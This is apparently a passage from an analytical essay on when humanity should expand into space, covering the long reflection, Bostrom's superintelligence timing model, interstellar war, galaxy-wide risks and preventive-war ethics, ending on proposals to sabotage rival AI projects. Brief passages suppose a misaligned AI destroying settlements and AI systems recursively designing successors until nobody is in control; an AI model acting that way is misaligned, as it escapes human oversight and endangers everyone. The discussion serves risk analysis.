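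The dispute over dark energy makes little difference for delays of up to a million years. If dark energy is constant, a million-year delay would lose us 0.02% of the reachable galaxies. If it fades away, we might lose none permanently. A collapse or a Big Rip would set a final deadline, but a million years would be a large part of the remaining time only if that deadline were very close by cosmic standards.

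### Leaving late but travelling fast

Armstrong advises anyone planning to settle the universe to take their time and then go very fast. A probe bound for a distant galaxy travels for billions of years, so even a slight increase in speed takes it much further, while leaving a little earlier gives it only a little more time to travel.

Stopping is harder than launching, because a probe has to carry the fuel it will use to slow down. Armstrong estimates that nuclear fission could stop a probe travelling at 50% of the speed of light, fusion at 80%, and antimatter at 99%. The distance a probe can cover is proportional to its speed, so the volume of space it can reach grows with the cube of its speed. Moving from fission to fusion would therefore put about four times as many galaxies within reach, and moving from fusion to antimatter would nearly double that number. A 0.1% increase in speed would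 add 0.3% to the number of reachable galaxies, 15 times as many as a million years of waiting would put out of reach.

This is a good reason to finish the engineering before setting out for distant galaxies, but it applies much less to nearby ones. A ship that is 0.1% faster saves only a few thousand years on the way to Andromeda, and settlers who arrived there early could use its resources for research. Further gains in speed also have limited value, because a civilisation that can already travel at 99% of light speed could reach only about 3% more galaxies, however much longer it spent on research.

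### What the time is for

A more important reason to wait is that people may not yet know what they should do with galaxies. Ord estimates that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved what the civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in five billion.

In *The Precipice*, Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. In the first, humanity reaches existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. In the second, the long reflection, it works out what it really wants. In the third, it pursues its potential. The reflection needn't produce a complete plan, but people should be confident about the broad shape of their aims before taking any step that could permanently settle the future. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) includes a passage in which the Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford, gives spreading to the stars as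 its example of such a step.

The order of the phases matters. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, or an average of nearly 0.2% a year, which is about nine million times the share of galaxies lost each year. Waiting loses little only once that risk has fallen, or if expanding sooner would do little to reduce it. Ord acknowledges that settlements around many stars would make a civilisation harder to wipe out, but they would be little help against a catastrophe that happened before anyone could build them.

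The philosopher William MacAskill, who with Ord did most to popularise the long reflection, bases the case for it on past moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet defended slavery. People today are probably making mistakes that their descendants will find just as shocking, and it would be better to discover them before spreading them across billions of galaxies. In an interview quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. Waiting that long would put two millionths of the reachable universe out of reach.

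More recently, MacAskill has proposed a broader goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", without specifying what that future would be. MacAskill compares it to high ground, which lost travellers should head for even if they don't yet know their final destination. Such a society might be rich, scientifically advanced, safe from catastrophe and able to avoid war. It would keep many futures open and conduct its debates so that better arguments won over time.

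The long reflection is one version of viatopia, but there could be others in which people kept building and experimenting. On this view, expansion should be judged mainly by whether it closes off better options. A fleet of mining ships that a later government could recall might be acceptable, but self-copying probes that carried one group's instructions and could never be recalled probably wouldn't be.

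### Would people ever agree?

MacAskill hopes that if there is a correct moral view, well-informed people with enough time would converge on it. Stocker doubts this, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's idea that genuine goods can be incompatible. Athens had broad political participation, and Sparta had discipline and compulsory military service. No city could have all the virtues of both, and more thinking wouldn't change that. Stocker also suspects that philosophers in a long reflection would defend whatever their own society depended on, as Aristotle did.

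Even if Berlin is right and people never agree on the best future, waiting could still help. They might agree that some futures would be terrible, or learn which of their disagreements came from mistakes about facts. They might also decide to give different ways of life their own regions of space. But if people would end up dividing the universe anyway, they may not need 10,000 years of philosophy first. A shorter delay, long enough to correct obvious errors and agree on how to share, would provide much of the benefit.

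The reflection might also be much quicker than its supporters imagine. Stocker cites an estimate that all human thought in history amounts to about 10³⁶ operations. A planet-sized computer running at 10⁴² operations a second could do as many in a millionth of a second. If moral philosophy were mostly computation, the wait might last only days. Stocker isn't convinced it is, because great works of philosophy have drawn on their writers' particular circumstances. Somebody would also have to build the computer without making an irreversible mistake.

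### Who would hold everyone back?

Hanson objects in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2021) that a long reflection would need something like a world government. Small decisions about work, technology and family life often push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to a change that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing every such change for centuries would require far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war. Ord would rather avoid a world government and use the fewest binding international rules that could keep humanity safe. Hanson doubts that so few rules would be enough.

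Hanson also expects that after centuries in a static world devoted to discussing values, many people would come to think the world should stay that way. If ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

This is a very strong objection to a complete freeze on social change. It is a weaker objection to a ban on sending probes to other stars, which would leave people free to change their laws, technology, families and beliefs, and perhaps to settle much of the solar system. Hanson accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time before especially important decisions. Someone would still have to enforce the ban, which would become harder as more people gained the means to launch a probe.

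The narrower ban could become permanent too, and that risk matters much more than the galaxies lost each year. A 1% chance of permanence would carry the same expected loss as about 50 million years of ordinary delay. An expiry date would help, because people who wanted to keep waiting would need to win the argument again. But an authority strong enough to enforce the ban might also be strong enough to cancel the expiry date.

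Stocker argues that to make the world safe enough for a long reflection, people might first have to create a global government or alter human nature, which are exactly the sort of decisions they were hoping to postpone. It is therefore implausible that humanity could become completely safe before making any important choices. Still, some choices are harder to undo than others. People have abolished governments, but nobody could recall a wave of probes already travelling between galaxies at nearly the speed of light.

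### People who would die waiting

Anyone who dies during the delay gets nothing from the expansion that follows. Bostrom recognised this in 2003 when discussing person-affecting views, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. A utilitarian who holds such a view can't always put safety before speed. People alive today might lose an enormous amount from delay if there is even a small chance that they could live long enough to benefit from settling space.

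Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this concern for the arrival of superintelligent AI. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising this to about 1,400 years, but that launching it might kill everyone immediately. If the chance of that is x, launching now increases people's life expectancy as long as

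(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research steadily reduces the danger, Bostrom's model gives the best time to wait as

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. (If the answer is negative, it is best not to wait at all.) Bostrom sets the death rates at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a starting risk of 20% then justifies a wait of about eight months, and a starting risk of 50% justifies about nine years. Both are a long way from 10,000 years.

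Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it fully. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom condemns Bostrom's paper as accelerationist. Disturbingly, the paper's simple calculation would slightly favour a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and let the rest live for 1,400 years, because it considers only the average number of years people have left. Bostrom also leaves future generations out of the model and says that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

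Even someone who accepts the model has much less reason to rush expansion into space than to rush superintelligence. In the model, living people benefit mostly from better medicine, which doesn't require settling other galaxies. A civilisation could cure ageing and then postpone interstellar expansion. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, about half of the people alive at the start of a thousand-year wait would survive to the end. Stocker would object that extending life so far is itself one of the major decisions the long reflection is meant to consider. That worry is reasonable, but letting billions of people die during the deliberation would be very hard to justify.

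Longer lives could also make it harder to stop waiting. Bostrom finds that when people are less likely to die during a delay, it can make sense to wait longer. People who are neither old nor ill might keep putting off a risky step, and whoever replaced them might have their own reasons to do the same. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent these repeated delays, but he is more concerned about them where one powerful actor or international body controls the timing.

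### When nobody else is supposed to move

The case for waiting has so far left out competition. Ord deliberately treats humanity as a single agent that can decide when to leave, and the yearly loss of one part in five billion includes only what the expansion of the universe puts out of reach, not what a rival might take. Bostrom's 2003 paper notes in a footnote that the larger the region we hope to settle, the less confident we can be that no alien civilisation will get to parts of it first.

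Human rivals could interrupt the wait much sooner. Stocker points out that a group might gain more by reaching the galaxy first than it would lose by cutting the reflection short. Others would know this, and the more they expected somebody to leave, the less reason they would have to stay. A thousand-year wait loses two parts in 10 million if everyone keeps to it, but if one company leaves in the second year, everyone else could lose whatever it manages to take and hold.

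## Leaving the stars unsettled for as long as possible

Supporters of a long reflection mostly expect humanity to settle the stars once it has decided how. Other writers think that expansion by anyone, including us, makes catastrophe more likely. If they are right, delay postpones the danger as well as giving us time to prepare, so every extra century at home is a gain.

### A war of all against all

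The philosopher Phil Torres made this case in a 2018 journal article and, more briefly, in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). Torres first argues that people on different planets would adapt to different conditions, partly through natural selection but mostly by using technology to alter their bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and politics would drift apart too. Eventually one group might be unable to understand another's intentions, or might even doubt that its members could feel pain.

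Groups that can't understand each other's intentions will struggle to trust each other. If one arms itself for protection, its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so the neighbour arms itself too, and the first group takes this as a threat. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people could escape this kind of fear by submitting to a common power, the Leviathan, strong enough to keep order. Torres doubts that any such power could govern the stars. Gliese 581 is a nearby star, but a police force travelling there at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to arrive. Deterrence might fail too, because a civilisation with thousands of neighbours might not know which of them had attacked it, and so couldn't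 credibly threaten to retaliate. Its enemies might attack with redirected asteroids, giant lasers or weapons nobody has thought of yet, and Torres expects defences to lag behind such weapons. A peaceful but frightened civilisation might decide that striking first was safest.

Torres therefore calls "every second of delayed colonization" immensely desirable in the journal article, as quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). The article recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Torres accepts that humanity must eventually leave Earth, because the Sun will make it uninhabitable in about a billion years.

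*Thomas Hobbes in Space* objects that these steps show only that we couldn't rule out a war, not that one is likely. Isolation might even keep the peace, since colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over. That is a good answer to the worry about wars of greed, but a colony could still reasonably fear a neighbour 200 light years away if that neighbour could destroy it without warning. Whether isolation would also prevent wars of fear therefore depends largely on whether such weapons are possible.

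### Ćirković's reply

The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, and that descendants who redesign themselves or live as software could lose these traits. Perhaps they could, but fear and uncertainty are enough to create a security dilemma without them. Selection could also bring the traits back if the most expansionist groups founded the most colonies, as Hanson expects at the frontier.

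Ćirković is more persuasive about weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. The stars would take at least ten million years to disperse, which would give the victims plenty of time to prepare. But an attacker wouldn't have to move any stars if it could send self-copying weapons to the inhabited planets, so this calculation rules out only attacks that pull the galaxy apart.

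Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating all expansion alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, and years or decades to reach nearby stars, which Ćirković compares to the delays in ancient empires. Settlers would be as isolated as Torres describes only across much larger distances, where messages take millennia. So even if Torres is right about the galaxy, a colony on Mars wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. Ćirković thinks war between stars would rarely be worthwhile, because defenders would have the advantage and there would be billions of undefended stars to take instead.

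The final objection is moral. People who stay on Earth will also diverge as they gain the power to modify themselves. If diversity inevitably leads to war, somebody ought to suppress it here too, and Ćirković points out that attempts to impose uniformity have caused many of history's worst atrocities. Torres's partial answer is that diversity is especially dangerous among the stars because no government could keep the peace there, as governments on Earth sometimes can. But keeping everyone on Earth would still take away an important freedom, and Torres is too quick to call the loss of some freedoms minor.

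### Deudney's case against colonies nearer home

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the international relations scholar Daniel Deudney argues that space colonies would themselves be a severe threat to humanity. He is mainly concerned with the solar system, so Ćirković's point about distance doesn't answer his argument.

Deudney doesn't oppose everything people do in space. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, explains that he divides space activity into three kinds:

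- Military expansion, which Deudney wants to restrain. He includes ballistic missiles, because they travel through space on the way to their targets.
- Planetary security, which he wants to expand. This includes science, protection from asteroids, and satellites that check whether countries are keeping to arms-control and environmental treaties.
- Habitat expansion, which he wants to give up. This includes colonies, mining on asteroids and moons, and very large structures in space.

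A Dyson swarm would belong to the last group. Deudney would keep humanity on Earth for at least a few centuries and possibly forever, according to *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (Cody_Fenwick, 2022).

Deudney is especially worried about asteroids. Technology that can push one away from Earth can also push one towards it, and Earth's strong gravity makes it an easy target and hard to defend. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, replies that bases around the solar system would also help us deflect natural asteroids, so the total risk might fall. Deudney has the stronger case, because natural asteroids pose so little risk. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that the chance of one causing our extinction is one in 100 million a year, or one in a million a century, and even perfect protection could remove no more than that. Settlement would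 therefore make us less safe if it added more than a one-in-a-million chance each century of somebody destroying humanity with an asteroid.

Gottlieb has a better reply to some of Deudney's other worries. Deudney expects settlers to develop dangerous technologies, including superintelligent AI, that people on Earth might have restrained, and to change until they are alien to us. But as Gottlieb points out, people may well build such AI and alter their bodies even if no one leaves Earth, so these dangers count against settlement only if settlement makes them worse.

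Deudney also fears for freedom on Earth. A world government with no outside enemies would have little need for military power. Independent colonies would give it rivals to prepare for, and the threat of war might push even a democratic world government towards tyranny.

Crawford agrees that anarchic expansion would be dangerous but thinks better institutions could make it safe. The United Nations could start by supervising space more closely, perhaps by giving the job to its defunct Trusteeship Council or creating a world space agency. Later, a federation could include each colony from the day the colony was founded, guarantee its people's rights and leave local matters to them. Crawford's model is the United States, which grew from 13 states to 50 with only one war between them. The solar system wouldn't be too big for a federation, because a message takes at most 20 minutes to reach Mars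 and about five hours to reach Pluto, while a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787.

The one exception, the American Civil War, is worrying because it was a war of secession, and a distant colony that could feed and arm itself might well want to secede. The comparison also fails beyond the solar system, since the nearest star is more than four light years away. Deudney doubts that humanity could govern space if it can't overcome its divisions on Earth, where conditions are much easier. Crawford answers that we will have to overcome them anyway to survive. Their practical advice is still close. If colonies are safe only inside a working federation, and no such federation exists, nobody should found a colony yet. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to build that federation.

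### Dangers that could destroy a galaxy

Expansion might also be fatal without a war. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (JordanStone, 2026) discusses disasters that could start in one star system and destroy civilisation throughout the galaxy. One is vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a sufficiently powerful experiment could create a bubble of different physics that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Another is a fleet of armed, self-copying probes. JordanStone also lists faster-than-light travel and contagious ideas that could bring down any civilisation that encountered them, and guesses that at least half of all such dangers are still unknown.

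If each of N settled systems has an independent chance p of starting such a disaster in a given century, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a one-in-a-million chance in each of a million systems, this comes to

1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Keeping the total risk across 100 billion systems at 1% a century would require holding each system's risk to one in ten trillion.

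Ćirković mentions a rule that an artificial risk is acceptable as long as it is smaller than the natural asteroid risk, which is one in a million a century. The rule may be sensible for one planet, but a million settlements that each only just satisfied it would probably destroy everyone within a century.

Settlement also protects people from smaller disasters, so the total risk falls before it rises, a point JordanStone credits to Ord. Suppose each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet, and that survivors elsewhere can resettle any lost planet.

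| Settled planets | Chance that all destroy themselves separately | Chance that one destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | almost zero | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost zero | 63% | 63% |

On these invented figures, humanity is safest with six planets. With more than about 105,000, it would be in greater danger than if it had never left Earth.

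The result depends heavily on the planets acting independently. JordanStone thinks advanced civilisations might converge on the same moral views, or at least agree not to risk destroying the universe. Settlers might also send identical AI systems to every star. If a million systems always made the same choice, they would in effect make only one decision, and the risk might be one in a million rather than 63%. With a thousand groups that each decided for all their planets, the risk would be about 0.1%. But a single flaw in the shared software could ruin every system at once. Uniformity also wouldn't prevent an accident if all the systems agreed to run an experiment that they wrongly believed to be safe.

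The formula also assumes that nobody can stop the disaster once it starts. That may be true of vacuum decay, at least for everyone the bubble can reach despite the expansion of the universe. It is less likely to be true of hostile probes, which settled systems might detect and destroy.

Finally, the risk depends on whether the danger is real. Ćirković regards vacuum decay as pure speculation. JordanStone puts the chance that galaxy-wide dangers exist and could destroy a galactic civilisation at anywhere from 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". On that range, the 63% for a million systems falls to between 13% and 44% a century, and even 13% would be a terrible risk to take on purpose. The total risk could never exceed 70%, however many stars people settled and however long they waited, because nobody can set off a disaster that physics doesn't allow.

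The danger comes from having many powerful, independent settlements, so reducing their number, power or independence would reduce it. JordanStone therefore doesn't conclude that people should stay home forever. Machines could gather energy from other stars without founding new societies there, or people could live in virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. The argument supports limiting the number of independent powers among the stars, and only indirectly supports leaving the stars alone.

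### Would settlements keep humanity alive?

The benefit of the first few planets in the table depends on some of them surviving whatever destroys the others. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settling space would reduce the risk of extinction enough to secure a long future. If the risk stayed at 10% a century, humanity could expect to last only about a thousand more years. Rendall disagrees in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, arguing that distance would make war between settlements difficult and usually pointless. Bolivia and Bhutan, for example, don't fight because they have so little to do with each other.

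Ord has argued that a misaligned AI on one planet would probably doom the rest. Rendall replies that an AI can't spread by radio unless somebody receives the signal. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and cut off contact. Most settlements might still fail, but humanity could have a long future even if only a few survived.

One commenter on Rendall's post objected that an AI capable of killing everyone on Earth could also send probes after the survivors. Spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thinks an AI would need strange motives to hunt down a few hermits, but it might want the matter and energy they were living on. Cutting off communications would protect a settlement against computer viruses and dangerous ideas, but not against a rival expanding into everything within reach.

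Isolation would also make it harder to check what a settlement was doing. A colony that had cut itself off to escape other people's disasters might start one of its own. The first colonies would offer little protection, because they would probably depend on Earth for manufactured goods. Rendall accepts that settling space might create worse risks than it removes, and claims only that it could make a very long future possible.

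### If others go anyway

Holding back does the most good when only one power can reach other stars, because the number of settled systems then stays at one. If two powers could each settle half a million systems, and one holds back while the other settles the full million, the formula still gives 63%, so the power that held back has lost its share without making anyone safer.

Aliens would create the same problem on a larger scale. Torres explicitly assumes that no aliens can colonise the universe. Ćirković points out that if some can, or if some evolve later, staying home would leave the universe to them. If Torres were also right about interstellar war, humanity would be an easy target on its single planet. JordanStone reluctantly accepts that the existence of aliens might strengthen the case for expanding quickly. The argument for staying home is therefore much stronger if aliens are rare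 or very far away.

Among human rivals, self-restraint can keep the number of settlers low only if it becomes a delay that the rivals agree to or have imposed on them. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) suggests what an agreement might look like. Tomasik thinks colonising space would probably increase total suffering, but would let others do it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. People who shared Torres's or Deudney's fears could offer a similar bargain, perhaps accepting a few supervised settlements in return for a ban on independent ones.

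Some people might refuse any bargain. Cody_Fenwick complains that Deudney doesn't adequately address the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth, and warns that fear of extinction could be used to justify extreme oppression. The best time to enforce a ban would be before anyone had a self-sufficient colony, while governments on Earth could still reach every potential settler. But that would mean using force against people who had not yet harmed anyone, to prevent dangers that might not exist.

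## Stopping a rival by force or denial

A hypothetical company is a month away from launching self-copying probes that will carry its charter to every star in the galaxy. It has harmed nobody, but once the probes leave, no court or army will be able to catch them. Disabling the launch site would probably sacrifice little. If the company later turned out to deserve to expand, it could still do so, and on Ord's figures each year of delay would make only one part in five billion of the reachable universe unreachable.

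The best case for imposed delay is that a rival can recover from being held back, but the people it shuts out may never recover. Losers usually have remedies, such as suing the winner, voting it out or outgrowing it, but these all depend on their keeping some power. People can want to stop the rival without thinking it wicked, if they think that it will soon be able to do whatever it likes and that nobody can be sure what that will be.

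### Why a promise to share isn't enough

The company could promise to share. Fighting is wasteful, so there should be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives reasons why states still fail to find such deals. One reason is that they hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides would accept a deal but one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

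Suppose two powers dispute a solar system worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value and leave the remaining 80 to the winner. The declining power has a 60% chance of winning today, but only a 20% chance once its rival's automated industry matures. If it fights now, it can expect 48 (60% of 80) and its rival can expect 32. Both would therefore prefer a peaceful split that gave, say, 58 to the declining power and 42 to its rival.

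The split wouldn't last. Once the rising power is stronger, it can expect 80% of 80, or 64, from a war, so it will insist on at least that much. That leaves the declining power at most 36, which is less than the 48 it can expect from fighting now, so it fights, although both sides would have preferred the split.

| Declining power's later chance of winning | Most it can count on if it waits | What it expects from fighting now | Does a deal exist? |
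|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 48 | Yes |
| 35% | 48 | 48 | Only just |
| 20% | 36 | 48 | No |
| 0% | 20 | 48 | No |

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. If war destroys a share d of the prize, and the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall by Δ, then for patient states no deal exists when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), fighting becomes worthwhile when the chance of victory falls by more than 25 percentage points. More destructive wars make peace easier to keep. If war would destroy half the prize, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat wouldn't make fighting worthwhile.

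The rising power could try to keep the peace by handing over everything it has now. In the example, this would work only if the period before the shift accounted for at least 19% of the prize's total value. That might be true of two kingdoms disputing a province. But if the prize is billions of years of sunlight, the next decade is a negligible part of it, and nothing the rising power can give up in that decade will compensate for what it could take afterwards.

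In the last row of the table, a power that is certain to lose still keeps 20, because its rival would rather concede that much than fight a destructive war. A rival that could conquer everyone without losses would not have that reason to concede anything. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes being sure to win from being able to win with few losses, and notes that a country that is sure to win might still leave its rivals alone.

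This argument applies even if no one expects an invasion. Fearon writes that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept", which fits a rival that could take the asteroids without fighting. The argument also applies without any misunderstanding, since each state in Fearon's model knows exactly what the other wants. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk a war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

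A rising power can make itself more trustworthy by giving away some of its new strength. European states that gained territory sometimes did this by letting their neighbours gain some too. Delaney suggests that a United States ahead in AI could do something similar by building AI systems that would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any new system that lacked the same safeguard. Unlike a promise, this might still bind the country after it had won. But other countries would have to be able to check the safeguard, and Delaney thinks the United States might be reluctant to restrict itself so tightly.

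Most growth is too slow to create this problem. In a paper introduced by Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that dangerous shifts in power usually come from a decision to arm, such as starting a nuclear weapons programme. A state has little reason to start such a programme if it knows that others would see it and attack, so preventive wars should happen mainly when programmes are hard to see. This is encouraging if the dangerous step is building a secret laboratory or a fleet of probes, but less so if the shift comes from an entire economy growing faster than its neighbours, as in Davidson's argument, because then there is no single decision to deter.

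### The ethics of acting early

Pre-emptive action strikes at an imminent threat, and preventive action strikes at one that may arise later. A purely self-interested state has no reason to care about the difference. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Powell shows that the same condition covers their case. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, peace fails when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is struck first. The condition is the same whether the state would lose those 25 points overnight or over ten years.

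The classic legal standard for when a threat is imminent enough to justify force comes from an incident in December 1837. A British force crossed from Canada into New York and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels, killing at least one man. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had used no more force than it needed. Britain accepted the standard but insisted that the attack had met it.

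There are good reasons for such a strict rule. Someone who points a gun at you has shown what they mean to do, and you have no other options left. If they are only saving up to buy one, they may never use it, and you still have time to talk to them or call the police.

The philosopher Michael Walzer finds the *Caroline* standard too narrow. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he would let a state strike first if its enemy has shown a clear intention to harm it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. His main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. But he rejects wars fought only to preserve a balance of power, because a neighbour does nothing wrong simply by growing stronger.

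A company about to launch its probes would meet Walzer's condition about waiting, but it might not meet his condition about intention, since it may want to settle the stars without wanting to harm anyone. The answer depends largely on whether permanently excluding people counts as harming them. Taking one unclaimed asteroid deprives nobody of property, but taking nearly all of them could leave other countries independent only for as long as the owner allowed it, and Walzer's theory is meant to protect political independence. A company that had announced it would let nobody else into space would therefore be a much more legitimate target than one that was merely ahead.

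In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher of law David Luban argues that a general rule allowing states to attack whenever they foresaw a serious threat would lead to far too many wars. Fear is usually mutual, so a rule that let India attack Pakistan would also let Pakistan attack India, making each more dangerous to the other. Luban would allow a narrow exception for a state threatened by a "rogue state" with a violent ideology, a record of acting on it and a growing capacity to do harm.

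Supporters of imposed delay can answer that the world recovers from most wars but might never recover from being shut out of space, so one permanent exclusion could be worse than many unnecessary wars. This is a serious argument, but either side in a bitter enough rivalry can make it. During the Cold War, many people on both sides believed that the other's victory would destroy everything they valued.

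### Imminence when a threat grows exponentially

Exponential growth makes it hard to say when a threat becomes imminent. If a rival's industry in space doubles every year and is now a thousandth of the size at which nobody could stop it, it will reach that size in about ten years. After five years it will be only about 3% of that size, and after nine years it will be about half. No single year stands out as the turning point, because the industry grows at the same rate throughout.

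If other countries need two years to prepare a response and the rival's industry doubles every year, they have to decide while it is a quarter of the critical size. If it doubles every four months, they have to decide when it is a sixty-fourth of that size and may look harmless. A rule that made them wait until the danger was obvious would leave them too little time to prepare.

Cyberattacks raise a similar problem because they can take effect almost instantly. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to how international law applies to cyberattacks, reports that most of its experts think a state may act in the last period in which it can still defend itself effectively, even if the attack is some way off, provided the attacker is clearly committed to attacking.

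When a threat grows exponentially, it makes sense to ask when it will be too late to act rather than when the harm will arrive. But the last chance to act might come years before the rival has decided what to do with its power. Requiring a clear commitment would then forbid any action, while dropping that requirement would permit an attack on anyone who was growing quickly. Under the *Caroline* standard, by contrast, the last chance to act and good evidence of hostile intentions tend to come at the same time.

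The best response may be to demand more from a rival long before force is justified. Other countries could ask for inspections while the rival's industry is small, and treat a refusal as some evidence about its intentions. They could also focus on irreversible steps, such as launching a fleet of probes that can never be recalled. A launch is a definite event, so it is much easier to say when one is imminent than to draw a line in gradual growth.

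### The proposals to attack the Soviet Union

The United States faced a closing window of this kind from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb programme, wrote soon after the Second World War that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to make nuclear weapons before it became a threat. According to an obituary in *Life* magazine, John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, said that if others wanted to bomb the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

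Others hoped that a threat would be enough, and in effect proposed to get an agreed delay by threatening to impose one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and to be prepared to go to war if it refused. Winston Churchill, then out of office, argued in October 1948 that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Soviets had the bomb.

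The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, but it had few weapons at first, and the argument over preventive war continued. In August 1950, the US Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week if ordered to. President Truman rejected preventive war, calling it a weapon of dictators.

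One reason the United States rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union was moral. *NSC-68*, the government's secret strategy paper of April 1950, said that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. The other reason was that it probably wouldn't have worked. The United States had only 13 nuclear weapons in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. A 1949 military study estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

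American intelligence also misjudged how much time was left. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, nearly four years after it actually did. A government that planned to strike at the last moment would have acted too late.

The people who thought a nuclear war was inevitable unless the West acted first were wrong. The Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, never used one in war, and dissolved in 1991. This is good evidence that very intelligent people can mistake the loss of an advantage for the loss of their last chance to prevent disaster, but much weaker evidence that waiting was safe. Even if the chance of a nuclear war over those decades was one in three, avoiding one was still twice as likely. Nobody knows what a preventive war would have led to.

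The comparison with expansion into space is also limited because the balance of power might be different. When the Soviet Union got the bomb, neither side could dominate the other, and mutual fear kept the peace. A rival that controlled most of the Sun's energy might have nobody to fear. The history is therefore more useful as a warning that governments judge timing and intentions badly than as evidence that people can always learn to live with a stronger rival.

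### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

The closest current proposal concerns artificial intelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect great powers to disable any foreign project that seems about to give a rival sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state could start with covert interference and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. If every power expected such sabotage, none would openly race for a monopoly, and all would be subject to delays imposed by rivals.

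MAIM's name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone, whereas a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, are especially concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. They think this could turn a country's small lead into total dominance within months or years, or leave nobody in control.

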